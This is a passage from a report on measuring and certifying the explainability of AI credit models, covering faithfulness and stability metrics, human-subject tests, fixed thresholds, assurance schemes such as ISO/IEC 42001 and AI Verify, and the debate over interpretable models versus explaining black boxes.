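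The replacement value is also a problem. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that it strongly affects how explanation methods rank when researchers remove or restore inputs in order of importance. In the loan case, replacing missed payments with zero would give a different drop from replacing them with the average. Some replacements also create unlikely applicants, such as a person with six missed payments and almost no debt, and the model's score for such a person may be of little use for understanding how it treats real applicants.

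*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree. This is sound advice for a researcher, but an assessor who has to pass or fail a product also needs to know which measure determines the result.

### Randomising the model

An explanation that describes a model should change when the model does. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presents two tests based on this idea. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a model's output. The first test replaced the model's learned parameters with random ones, layer by layer. The second trained a new model on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a model trained on the correct labels.

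Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed when the model's parameters were randomised. Simple gradients and GradCAM passed. Some of the maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. People who saw a bird's outline highlighted could easily have believed that the map explained why the model recognised a bird.

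*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later weakened the conclusions about particular methods by showing that the results depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. An assessor still cannot rely on an explanation's appearance alone. For a loan model, an assessor could run the explanation software on a copy of the model with random parameters. If the letters still gave missed payments as the reason, the company would have to explain why, but different letters would not prove that the original ones were right.

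A test with a known answer is stricter. For example, the assessor can run the software on a points table and check whether it finds the right shares. *XAI-Units* (2025) is a benchmark of unit tests for attribution methods, modeled on the small checks programmers run on pieces of code. Software that passes on a points table can still go wrong on a more complicated model.

### Stability

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues measure stability by how far the shares move when an applicant's figures change slightly:

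sensitivity = size of the change in the shares ÷ (size of the change in the score + δ)

The small constant δ prevents division by zero. Suppose the applicant's income rises by €10 and her score stays at 0.62. Software that estimates the shares from a few random samples now gives +0.14 for missed payments, +0.22 for debt ratio, +0.09 for years in the job and −0.03 for income. The size of the change is √(0.08² + 0.07² + 0.01²), or about 0.107, and debt ratio has replaced missed payments as the main reason for her score.

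Because the score did not change, only δ remains in the denominator. The sensitivity is about 11 with δ at 0.01 and about 107 with δ at 0.001. A limit on this measure would be meaningless unless the standard also fixed δ. Reporting how often a small change in the inputs alters the main reason would be simpler and more relevant to the applicant.

The reasons can change even when nothing about the applicant does. An exact Shapley calculation needs the score for every combination of typical and actual inputs. Four inputs give 16 combinations, but 20 give more than a million, so software usually estimates from samples. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes a refusal in a German credit dataset where rerunning the popular SHAP software on the same applicant gave substantially different top reasons. Retraining the model adds further variation, because models with similar accuracy can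 work differently inside. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) warns that such instability can undermine regulators' confidence in explanations of credit models.

*When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026), a paper on financial fraud, uses Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that equals 1 when all of them are identical. Across 30 random subsamples of 200 cases, the overall ranking of inputs had a W of 0.99 for a model built from decision trees, but only about 0.50 for two kinds of neural network. The researchers set their own cut-off, treating values above 0.7 as suitable for regulatory documents. Because W in this test describes the ranking over many cases, a bank could reach 0.99 and still give the same applicant different reasons on different days.

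No measure of stability shows whether the reasons are true. A letter that blamed missed payments for every refusal would be perfectly stable.

### Disagreement between methods

If two explanation methods give different reasons for the same refusal, an assessor can measure how much they agree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) defines feature agreement as the number of inputs that both methods rank in their top k, divided by k. If one method's top two inputs are missed payments and debt ratio, and the other's are missed payments and years in the job, their feature agreement is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. A stricter version counts only inputs that both methods put at the same rank.

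Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies, 21 of whom said they often saw explanation methods disagree. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. Disagreement was stronger on credit records with 20 features than on criminal justice records with seven, and at least as strong for neural networks as for simpler models. In 86% of the answers to a follow-up survey, people either settled disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

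Agreement between explanation methods is weak evidence that an explanation is right, because similar methods can share a flaw. Methods can also disagree without any of them being wrong, since they may measure different things, but disagreement lets a company choose the most convenient explanation. A standard could mostly prevent this by requiring the provider to name its method before it sees the test results. Developers can also deliberately build systems whose explanations hide what drives the decisions, so the assessor should choose the test cases.

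### How researchers check their own methods

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed papers from major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of the 312 that introduced an explanation method, a third supported it only with examples that looked convincing, and a fifth tested it with users. Nauta and colleagues list 12 qualities of an explanation and warn against confusing plausibility with correctness. A letter that cites missed payments as the reason for a decision sounds sensible even if the software chose that reason at random, while a reason that sounds odd may accurately describe how an odd model works.

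Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Among 18,254 papers with keywords about explainability, they identified 128 with a human study, or 0.7%. Their search covered every paper with the keywords, including many that introduced no method, and it could miss studies that described their participants in unusual terms, so the lower figure does not mean that human testing declined sharply after 2020. Both reviews still imply that a company can pick a well-known explanation method that nobody has tried on people like its customers.

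### Simulatability

In a simulatability test, participants predict what the model will decide. One group sees the explanation and the other doesn't:

gain = share correct with the explanation − share correct without it

Suppose 200 people each judge one loan application. Without the explanation, 60 of 100 predict the model's decision correctly, and with it 78 of another 100 do. The gain is 18 percentage points, but chance affects both results. The 95% interval is

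18 ± 196 × √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 100 + 0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 100),

which runs from about 5 to 31 points. The explanation almost certainly helped, though the true gain could be small. The calculation assumes one judgement per person. If 20 people made ten judgements each, their answers would not be independent, and the real uncertainty would probably be larger.

The largest early experiments show why this measure isn't enough. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, but the model used either two or eight features, and participants either saw the feature weights or had them hidden. Simulation error was the gap between the model's prediction and a participant's guess at it.

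In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the workings of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. They did not follow those predictions more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs, although doing so would have improved their estimates. Participants then saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who could see the model's workings corrected this mistake less than people with a black box.

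Information overload is the likely reason. When the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, the difference between the groups almost disappeared. A short warning that an application is unusual might therefore help a loan officer more than another chart.

### Appropriate reliance

A loan officer relies on a model appropriately if she follows it when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. An assessor needs a figure for each:

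correct acceptance = right recommendations followed ÷ all right recommendations

correct override = wrong recommendations rejected ÷ all wrong recommendations

Suppose the model is right about 80 of 100 applications, so the officer would make 80 correct decisions by accepting every recommendation. Without explanations, she follows 76 of the correct recommendations and rejects 4 of the 20 wrong ones, so she also makes 80 correct decisions. With explanations, she follows 72 and rejects 8, which is again 80. Her accuracy has not changed, but she catches twice as many of the model's mistakes and overrules four more of its correct recommendations.

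Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also used weight of advice, which divides the change in a person's estimate by the distance between their first estimate and the model's. If the officer first estimates the applicant's risk at 0.30, sees the model's estimate of 0.62 and revises hers to 0.46, the weight is 0.16 ÷ 0.32 = 0.5. This measures how much the model influenced her, but not whether she should have relied on it.

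In lending, an assessor often can't tell which refusals were wrong, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The assessor can get around this by planting known errors, as the Financial Conduct Authority did in its experiment with credit profiles.

The test also has to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reveals the two in separate stages for this reason. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 27 articles on classification tasks, found that AI with explanations improved performance by about half a standard deviation (0.52) compared with no help, but by only 0.09 compared with the same kind of AI without explanations. In studies with a low risk of bias, the improvement over AI without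 explanations was 0.05, which Haag could not distinguish from zero. In those with a high risk, it was 0.28.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues reached a similar result with people closer to the loan officer's position. Their 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 case reviews, each with one of eight kinds of Shapley explanation or none. No kind reliably improved accuracy, but three raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by roughly 50 to 60%, which is worrying if the decisions are no better. The accuracy estimates were imprecise, so a modest benefit remains possible.

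The researchers also checked whether the usual automatic measures predicted what the analysts thought of the explanations. Analysts did not rate explanations as clearer when they scored better on faithfulness or concentrated on fewer inputs, and the more concentrated explanations were associated with lower confidence. A good automatic score therefore cannot replace a test with readers.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments and finds that in one, all three kinds of explanation reliably helped people detect deceptive texts. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and the explanations helped only a little, as expected, because they added little to what people already knew. Similarly, a chart of missed payments adds little for a loan officer who has the payment record open.

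These studies mostly concern people who make decisions with a model's help. Researchers would have to test separately whether a letter is useful to an applicant, who never sees the model and may want to contest the result.

### Which measures are ready for a standard

A measure is repeatable if two assessors who follow the same instructions reach nearly the same figure. Most of the measures can meet this condition if the standard specifies enough detail.

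| Measure | What the standard has to fix | Ready now? |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural accuracy | The sample, with separate results for refusals and cases near the limit | Yes |
| Whether the named input causes the largest drop | The sample and the replacement values | Yes, if the assessor can run the model |
| Stability of the main reason | The number of reruns and the size of the changes | Yes |
| Infidelity, correlation and similar scores | The changes to test, the scale and the way to combine results | Only to compare explanations of one model |
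| Simulatability | The readers, the questions, the comparison group and the number of people | Yes, within a sector |
| Appropriate reliance | The task, the users and the planted errors | Not in a horizontal standard |

Checking whether the named input causes the largest drop is a narrow test of faithfulness. It ignores the size of the shares and can miss inputs that matter only in combination. But the result is simply the percentage of letters that pass, and an assessor with access to the model can easily test thousands of them.

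*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) turns experts' ratings of explanation methods into a compliance score. The score can help a company choose a method, but it applies to the method in general and can't show whether a particular bank has installed it badly. It should therefore not replace tests on the bank's own letters.

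### Fixed thresholds

Without a numerical threshold, a provider can run every test, report poor results and still claim to conform. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) argues that standard measures and benchmarks would clarify what regulators require and reduce the bias that arises when people choose the measures they prefer. A common threshold would also let a bank compare two suppliers and give an assessor firm grounds to fail one.

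One objection is that the threshold has no scientific basis. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), which covers model accuracy, observes that EU standards typically avoid hard questions of value and that researchers don't agree on acceptable error rates. The same is true of explanations, and no study shows that 80% of readers is enough and 75% too few. Another objection is that a provider under pressure to reach the threshold may write letters that suit the test questions but serve applicants badly.

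Chance variation in tests with people makes it expensive to prove that an explanation meets a threshold. Suppose a standard required companies to prove a gain of at least 15 points in simulatability. The result of 18 points would not be enough, because its confidence interval reaches down to 5. At the same rates of success, the company would need almost 1,800 people in each group to raise the lower end to 15. A large software company could afford a test of that size, but a small one probably couldn't.

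*Governance-as-Code* (2026) offers a compromise, which it developed for the robustness of generative AI. The provider declares its own level, and the threshold follows from it:

threshold = the higher of (the floor) and (the claimed level − the permitted decline)

Suppose a sector profile for consumer credit requires at least 90% of letters to name the input with the largest effect. If a company claims 96% and the permitted decline is 2 points, its threshold is 94%. A retrained model that reached only 92% would fail, even though it cleared the 90% floor. But a cautious company can claim only 90% and never face a higher threshold, so the level of the floor still matters a lot.

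Bisconti and Galisai propose putting test methods in the horizontal standard and minimum requirements in the sector profiles. This is probably the best arrangement for now, provided that companies also have to publish their results. Minimum requirements are easiest to defend for statements that are either true or false. If a bank's letter tells an applicant that a debt ratio of 35% would have got her the loan, and the model would still have refused her, the letter is wrong whatever researchers decide about faithfulness. Setting a minimum for how well readers understand their letters is harder, and the committee should first see results from real borrowers.

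## How do assurance schemes use explainability in practice?

Tests of explanations help applicants only if someone runs them. The bank can choose from several assurance schemes and guides to show outsiders that it uses AI responsibly. Most look at how an organisation manages its AI, and few involve running the model.

### Certificates for a management system

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for organisations. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* summarises it as requirements for establishing, implementing, maintaining and continually improving an AI management system. An auditor reads policies, interviews staff and samples records. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must apply each one or justify leaving it out. Some controls cover the information the organisation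 gives to users and other interested parties. Explainability appears in an informative annex, as part of an objective that an organisation might set.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the certification bodies that carry out these audits, including what their auditors must know about AI. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. Better-trained auditors may ask harder questions about explanations, but they still audit a management system.

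Companies sometimes overstate what the certificate shows. When the carbon-accounting firm Cedars Digital (2026) announced its certificate, an executive called it a promise that the AI behind its products is "governed properly, without compromise". The certifier, SGS, said only that the company had established a governance framework in line with international standards. A customer reading the executive's statement could easily think that SGS had tested the products.

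### How a certified bank could mislead its applicants

Suppose the bank has a written procedure for refusal letters. A manager is responsible for it, the compliance team approves the wording, staff take a course, and the bank files a copy of every letter. Under the procedure, staff must cite the input with the largest average influence on the model's scores. The table shows the result for three refused applicants, starting with the one who scored 0.62. A typical applicant scores 0.20.

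| Applicant | Missed payments | Debt ratio | Other inputs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.22 | +0.15 | +0.05 | 0.62 |
| Second | +0.02 | +0.33 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Third | +0.35 | +0.02 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.17 | | |

Missed payments have the largest average, so all three letters cite them. This is wrong for the second applicant, because her score is higher than typical almost entirely due to her debt ratio. She has missed about as many payments as other people, so the letter sounds plausible to her and she has little reason to complain.

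The auditor would find that the bank has a procedure, trains its staff and keeps complete records. The bank could therefore keep its certificate even if one letter in three gave a false reason. An auditor who reran the model for a few refused applicants would quickly notice the false reasons, but an audit of the management system can be completed without this check, as can an audit against EN 18286, the European quality management standard.

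Process audits are still useful because a test covers only one version of the model. Under a management system, the company assigns someone to repeat the test after retraining. Going through a process can also reveal problems. When Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2025) piloted an impact assessment for government AI, participants reported that it helped them identify risks their existing arrangements had missed, including risks about explainability. This evidence is self-reported, but it suggests that people overlook explanations when nobody asks about them.

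### NIST, IEEE and the UK guidance

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework addresses explanations more directly. One of its intended outcomes is that an organisation explains, validates and documents its model, and interprets the output in context. It uses "explainability" for how a system works and "interpretability" for what its output means for the purpose at hand. The framework is voluntary and NIST issues no certificates for it, so a bank that says it follows the framework is reporting its own assessment unless it has hired someone to check.

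IEEE CertifAIEd can certify a particular product. Its criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy, and an assessor compares evidence about the product with the criteria that suit its risks. This examines the loan model more closely than an audit of the whole bank would. However, the transparency criteria cover the values built into a system and the disclosure of choices made in developing and operating it, so a bank could disclose all of those choices and still give the second applicant the wrong reason.

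The UK guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, starts from what the affected person needs. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, published it in May 2020. They describe six types of explanation. For a refused applicant, these would cover:

- the reasons for the refusal (which the guidance calls the rationale)
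- who is responsible for the system and whom to ask for a review
- what data the bank used about her
- what the bank did to keep its decisions fair
- how accurate and reliable the system is
- how the decision might affect her

A letter built on this list would be much more useful than the bank's current one. But the guidance is advisory, and no assessor certifies that a company has followed it. The ICO placed the guidance under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the British rules on automated decisions.

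The ICO's *Annexe 3* describes a "seemingly unavoidable trade-off" in surrogate models, which are simple models that imitate a complicated one. A surrogate must be simple enough for people to understand but complex enough to represent what the original does. The ICO suggests measuring the match with R², the share of the variation in the original model's scores that the surrogate reproduces. Like behavioural accuracy, R² is an average, so it can hide errors near the limit.

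### AI Verify, step by step

Singapore's AI Verify combines a checklist with software that tests the model. Both are maintained by the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). A company can use them to assess itself or give them to an external auditor. The current *AI Verify Testing Framework* dates from 29 May 2025, when the foundation extended it to generative AI. It covers 11 principles, including explainability. The foundation lists 106 process checks online, including 15 on transparency and one on explainability.

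For the loan model, the explainability part would go like this:

1. The company answers the process check. The desired outcome is that it prefers models that are interpretable or can better explain their output. If it chose a less explainable model, it has to document its reasons, the risks and the trade-offs. Under AI Verify Foundation's *Complete Process Checklist*, "Yes" means that the company has documentary evidence, and the other answers are "No" and "Not Applicable".
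2. It prepares the model and the data. According to AI Verify Foundation's *FAQs*, 100 test cases are a good number, and the company has to convert categories written as text into numbers.
3. It runs one or more of the three explainability tests in AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*. SHAP estimates Shapley values. A partial dependence plot shows the average prediction as one input changes. Accumulated local effects add up the changes in the prediction over small intervals of an input.
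4. It puts the results into a report. For the partial dependence test, AI Verify Foundation's *Explainability Tests* shows how to do this by dragging charts onto a page.

A memo explaining why the company preferred machine learning to a points table would be evidence for the first step. The framework does not specify how good the memo's reasons have to be.

A separate transparency check is more relevant to the applicant. Under it, companies should tell the people affected which factors led to a decision. The suggested evidence is a message such as "You are being shown this product because you bought this item." The bank's letters would count as such evidence. An assessor would catch false letters by comparing them with the SHAP test results, but the check does not require this comparison.

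The software handles the kinds of model that banks commonly use. AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 quick start guide* lists logistic regression, decision trees, random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks. According to the Foundation's *Standalone model vs Model pipeline*, a tester working with tabular data can also connect to a model over the internet, whatever software the company used to build it. The bank could therefore test a supplier's model without seeing inside it. The explainability tests work only on tabular data, but some robustness tests also handle images.

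The framework includes analysis of feature contributions as a test for traditional AI but has no equivalent test for generative AI. For a chatbot, the company documents its choice of model and applies techniques such as counterfactual prompts, which show how the answer changes when the question changes. The foundation accepts that it may be impossible to explain how a black-box model reached an output, and suggests relying on accountability and transparent communication in those cases.

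### What the AI Verify report contains

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) uses an invented company with a credit-risk model as its example. It predates the current framework but shows what such a report contains.

The SHAP chart ranks eight inputs by their average influence, with loan amount and income first, followed by age, gender and race. The commentary on the chart does not mention that age, gender and race rank so high, and the report's fairness test covered only gender. The commentary suggests that the company share the factors with its stakeholders, or group them into broader categories if the details are confidential. A bank that took this advice could group age, gender and race under "personal circumstances".

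The chart shows the size of each influence but not its direction, so a reader can't tell whether a higher income raised or lowered the predicted risk. It also describes the model's behaviour over all the test cases, so the bank would repeat the mistake in the three-applicant example if it took the reason for its letters from this chart. In the example command for its SHAP software, AI Verify also requests a global explanation, based on 25 cases. With so few cases, the order of the inputs might change if another sample were used.

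The summary page shows that all three technical tests ran successfully. This means only that the software finished, regardless of the results. In the robustness test, the model was right 50% of the time on the original data and 26% of the time on altered data. Because the model chooses between two outcomes, random guessing would have done as well on the original data. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) acknowledged that the toolkit sets "no pass or fail", so companies should not describe a completed report as a pass.

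| Scheme or guide | What an assessor examines | What a good result means for explanations |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, with auditors who meet ISO/IEC 42006 | Policies, responsibilities and records | The organisation manages the information it gives about its AI |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Whatever the organisation asks for | The organisation has worked on explaining and interpreting its model |
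| AI Verify | Checklist answers, evidence and test results | The company has documented its choice of model and charted the main inputs |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | Evidence about one product | The product met the transparency criteria applied to it |
| ICO and Turing guidance | No certification | None, though an organisation can use it to plan its letters |

### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

A pilot in Singapore provides some of the best public evidence of what testers do when a company gives them access to its AI application. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* (2025) matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 testing firms between February and May 2025. The organisations came from ten industries, including banking and health care. Every application had to use a large language model or a similar model for images or sound, so the pilot did not cover scoring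 models like the bank's.

| Tester | Application | What the tester checked |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly | MIND Interview's tool for screening job candidates | Differences in results by sex and race |
| PwC | Standard Chartered's generator of emails to wealth management clients | False or contradictory statements, and consistency between drafts |
| Resaro | Tookitaki's anti-money-laundering assistant | Whether its reports had the right amounts, dates and names |
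| Softserve | Changi General Hospital's summaries of medical reports | The facts and recommendations in the summaries |
| Guardrails AI and PRISM Eval | Changi Airport's chatbot | Unsafe content, invented answers and unnecessary refusals |

Explanations hardly featured. Accuracy was the most common risk, listed for at least 15 applications. The chart of risks has no category for explainability. The nearest category, inadequate transparency to users, applied to at most two applications. Of the five, the candidate-screening tool is the most similar to the loan model. Fairly's published measures show whether the tool favoured one group over another, but not whether a rejected candidate could find out why they were rejected.

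Some testers measured "faithfulness", by which they meant whether an answer matched its source documents, not whether an explanation reflected what drove a decision. Even this narrower meaning caused confusion. The foundation warns that some measures check whether the source supports an answer, while others check only that the source does not contradict it. A bank that bought a "faithfulness test" for its refusal letters would need to ask which meaning the tester intended.

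The hospital test is more encouraging. Softserve graded the final summary, but it also compared the facts the model had extracted with a correct list, and ran those facts through the medical guideline's decision tree to see whether the recommendation followed. If a recommendation was wrong, these checks could show whether the model had misread the report or misapplied the guideline. The foundation recommends testing intermediate steps like this for high-stakes uses. The method worked here because the guideline was already a set of explicit rules, which a credit model lacks.

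Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, and most testers used only a few hundred test cases. Testers had trouble finding or generating suitable data for 13 of the applications. Language models graded the output for 14 applications, and people usually checked the grades. The foundation concluded that human experts were needed at every stage and that companies underestimate how much of the experts' time testing takes.

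The organisers did not seek access to the test results, so the pilot shows what firms tested but not how well the applications performed. IMDA and AI Verify Foundation followed it in July 2025 with a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. The foundation's overview lists a lack of appropriate human oversight or recourse among the risks, which is at least closer to the concerns of someone who wants to contest a refusal.

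Singapore's newest guide covers AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. Chee (2026) reports in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* that testers using the guide check which tools an agent used, what information it accessed and whether it kept to its permissions. They use logs of the agent's activity, so they do not have to trust its own account.

### Do two assessors reach the same result?

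There is very little evidence on whether auditors agree about explanations. Two of the pilot's applications had two testers each, which could have provided some. But at the airport, PRISM Eval probed the chatbot for unsafe content while Guardrails simulated ordinary travellers' questions, so their results can't show whether they would have agreed. Participants asked for standards that would lead two testers of the same system to the same outcome, which suggests they did not yet expect this.

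Using the same software doesn't guarantee comparable results. In *AI Verify technical tests*, a team at the Dutch interior ministry, MinBZK, considered using the toolkit. It liked the ready-made tests, including SHAP, but noted that results depend on how each test's developer implemented it. Two auditors could both report "SHAP values" for the loan model but rank the inputs differently. World Privacy Forum's *Risky Analysis*, a review of AI governance tools, found that some use measurement methods in unsuitable ways or contexts.

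Auditors might agree more if they collected the same evidence. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a chart of who is responsible at each stage, interview questions for each group, a scale for rating how well a system follows good practice, and a report template modelled on accountancy. The researchers applied them to a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's housing allocation tool, and interviewed experts about the approach. Fixed questions make audits easier to compare, but several auditors would have to assess the same system independently to show whether they agree.

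### Public records of algorithms

Some transparency schemes rely on publication instead of an assessor. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template in which public bodies describe an algorithmic tool, how it affects decisions, what data it uses and what its risks are. The government introduced the standard in 2021 and announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to use it. But the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that only 33 records were online that January. Departments have published more since.

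The public body fills in the record itself, and the record describes the tool as a whole. Someone refused a benefit could learn from it that a tool was involved, but not which facts counted against them. The record is still a useful first step, because people can hardly ask for an explanation of a system they don't know about. The scheme does not cover private lenders.

The British government also has a framework for testing its own AI, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025) lists explainability among the qualities that teams have to consider, along with fairness and robustness. But the framework is a common foundation that departments can adapt, so they may test explanations differently.

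### How assurance work feeds into standards

Standards committees can learn from assurance schemes which requirements people are able to check. One of the Singapore pilot's original aims was to supply material for future testing standards, and the OECD gives the same aim for the pilot's successor. However, the pilot is of little help in writing a clause on explanations, because hardly anyone tested them.

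A second route is the crosswalk, a table that matches the items in one framework with those in another so that a company can reuse its evidence. The AI Verify Foundation has mapped its framework to ISO/IEC 42001, and the chair of SC 42 welcomed the mapping as a practical step towards harmonisation. Crosswalks can save a lot of duplicated work, but they can also mislead, because matching items may need different evidence. For example, a policy on informing users might satisfy an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, while AI Verify's explainability test requires someone to run the model.

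The AI Standards Hub connects people who do assurance with those who write standards. The Alan Turing Institute runs it with BSI and the National Physical Laboratory. Users can search its catalogue by topic, and the entries under explainability and transparency include less familiar documents such as a Danish specification, DS/PAS 2500-1. The Hub also holds a summit where standards bodies and assurance firms can share their experience. After the Glasgow summit, Partnership on AI's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* called for standards, evaluation frameworks and independent oversight to develop together.

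The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, favours certifying or registering individual professionals as a first step, because accrediting whole firms is harder while there are few agreed standards to check them against. The government planned a consortium to write a code of ethics and a skills framework, and to work out what information assessors need from the companies they examine. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. The work on information could matter most for explainability, because an assessor who gets only copies of a company's written explanations, and cannot run the model, cannot tell whether the reasons in them are true.

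### Who chooses and pays the assessor?

The bank chooses and pays its certifier. A certifier that fails too many clients may lose business to a more lenient one, even if every auditor is honest. Partnership on AI's *Closing the assurance divide* (2026) counts universities and civil society groups among the independent assessors. Both depend less on the company's money but often have no access to its model.

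The client can influence an assessment through its scope as well as through the fee. In the Singapore pilot, each company decided which risks mattered most, and testers examined a selection of those. This is sensible when a company wants to improve its product. But a bank that chose the risks could leave out its refusal letters, and even an excellent assessment could then miss them.

Some of the several proposed remedies are already in use. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars certifiers from advising clients on the management systems they certify. For instance, Deloitte advised Cedars Digital and SGS certified it. The rule stops certifiers from assessing systems they advised on, although the client still pays them.

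Accreditation adds an outside check on the assessor. Singapore announced its first five accredited AI testing firms on 14 October 2026: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five had tested applications in the pilot. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports that the programme recognises each firm only for specific kinds of testing, so a buyer should ask whether a firm's accreditation covers testing explanations. According to Chee, the evaluators look at competence, track record, capacity to deliver and financial sustainability. Firms pay no fees and have to renew after 12 months, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation*. The foundation therefore loses no accreditation income when it rejects a firm, but the firms still depend on their clients.

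Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* discusses how to create demand for good assurance instead of "performative compliance". A more drastic approach is to stop companies from choosing their own assessors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year test of this approach with pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

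The experiment depended on a number that a second auditor could measure again. A regulator could do the same for the bank's letters by having a second assessor rerun the model on a sample of refusals and check the reasons given. An auditor's judgement that the bank manages its explanations well would be much harder to recheck.

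## Should standards require explanations of models that nobody can fully explain?

An assessor who reruns the bank's model can check whether a refusal letter names the right input, even if nobody can follow how the model combines its inputs. Some researchers think this check is not enough for loans and want to replace opaque models with ones people can understand. Others would keep the opaque models and explain them afterwards, or rely more on tests than on explanations. All of these approaches have difficulty with large language models, which can produce fluent reasons for almost anything.

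### Replace the model with one that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build interpretable models from the start. Rudin calls a model interpretable if its form is restricted so that it is useful to someone or follows what people know about the field. For example, developers could build a credit model in which an extra missed payment never improves a score.

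Rudin's main objection is to explanations that imitate a black box with a simpler model. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong for a tenth of the people who receive it. It can also predict the original's outputs well while using different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica journalists built a simple model of COMPAS scores. Their model depended on race, and they concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

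This argument is weaker against explanations that do not imitate the model. For example, the statement that the applicant would have passed with a debt ratio of 35% is either true or false. Rudin's objection to such statements is instead that the smallest change on paper may not be the smallest change for a particular person.

Rudin proposes two possible rules. The stricter would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She concedes that the strict rule, applied too broadly, could discourage companies from working on problems where machine learning would help.

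Interpretable models take effort to build. One approach is to search for the set of rules that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the accuracy that the developer would give up to have one rule fewer. With λ at 0.01, five rules that misclassify 12% of loans score 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17. Nine rules that misclassify 10% score 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.19, so the developer keeps the five. Finding the best set can be a very hard computing problem, though Rudin reports that one algorithm solved it in under a minute for criminal records from Broward County, Florida. It produced three rules about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors.

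### Keep the complex model and explain it

In *The EU Should Clarify the Distinction Between Explainability and Interpretability*, however, Grady of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warned that the proposed AI Act would effectively ban black boxes if it required every high-risk system to be interpretable. He argued that performance matters more than interpretability in systems that ease traffic congestion or recognise speech in emergency calls, and that interpretable systems are easier to cheat. Students, for example, could work out what an automated essay marker rewards. Grady wanted providers to clarify how each high-risk system can be explained, without the Act prescribing a method.

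Grady accepts two points that help the other side. Different explanation algorithms can give different explanations, and the provider chooses the algorithm, which is a problem when the provider and the person affected have opposing interests. He also names bank loans as a case where interpretability is "the chief value", so he and Rudin largely agree about an applicant who is refused a loan.

Most of the eight European experts in law, compliance and AI interviewed for *From Regulation to Interaction* (Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci, 2025) wanted explanations adapted to the user and the field. Two described a conflict between interpretability and accuracy, which one called "a fundamental trade-off". The interviews are evidence that some experts believe in this trade-off, but they don't test whether it exists.

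### Rely on tests, monitoring and structured argument

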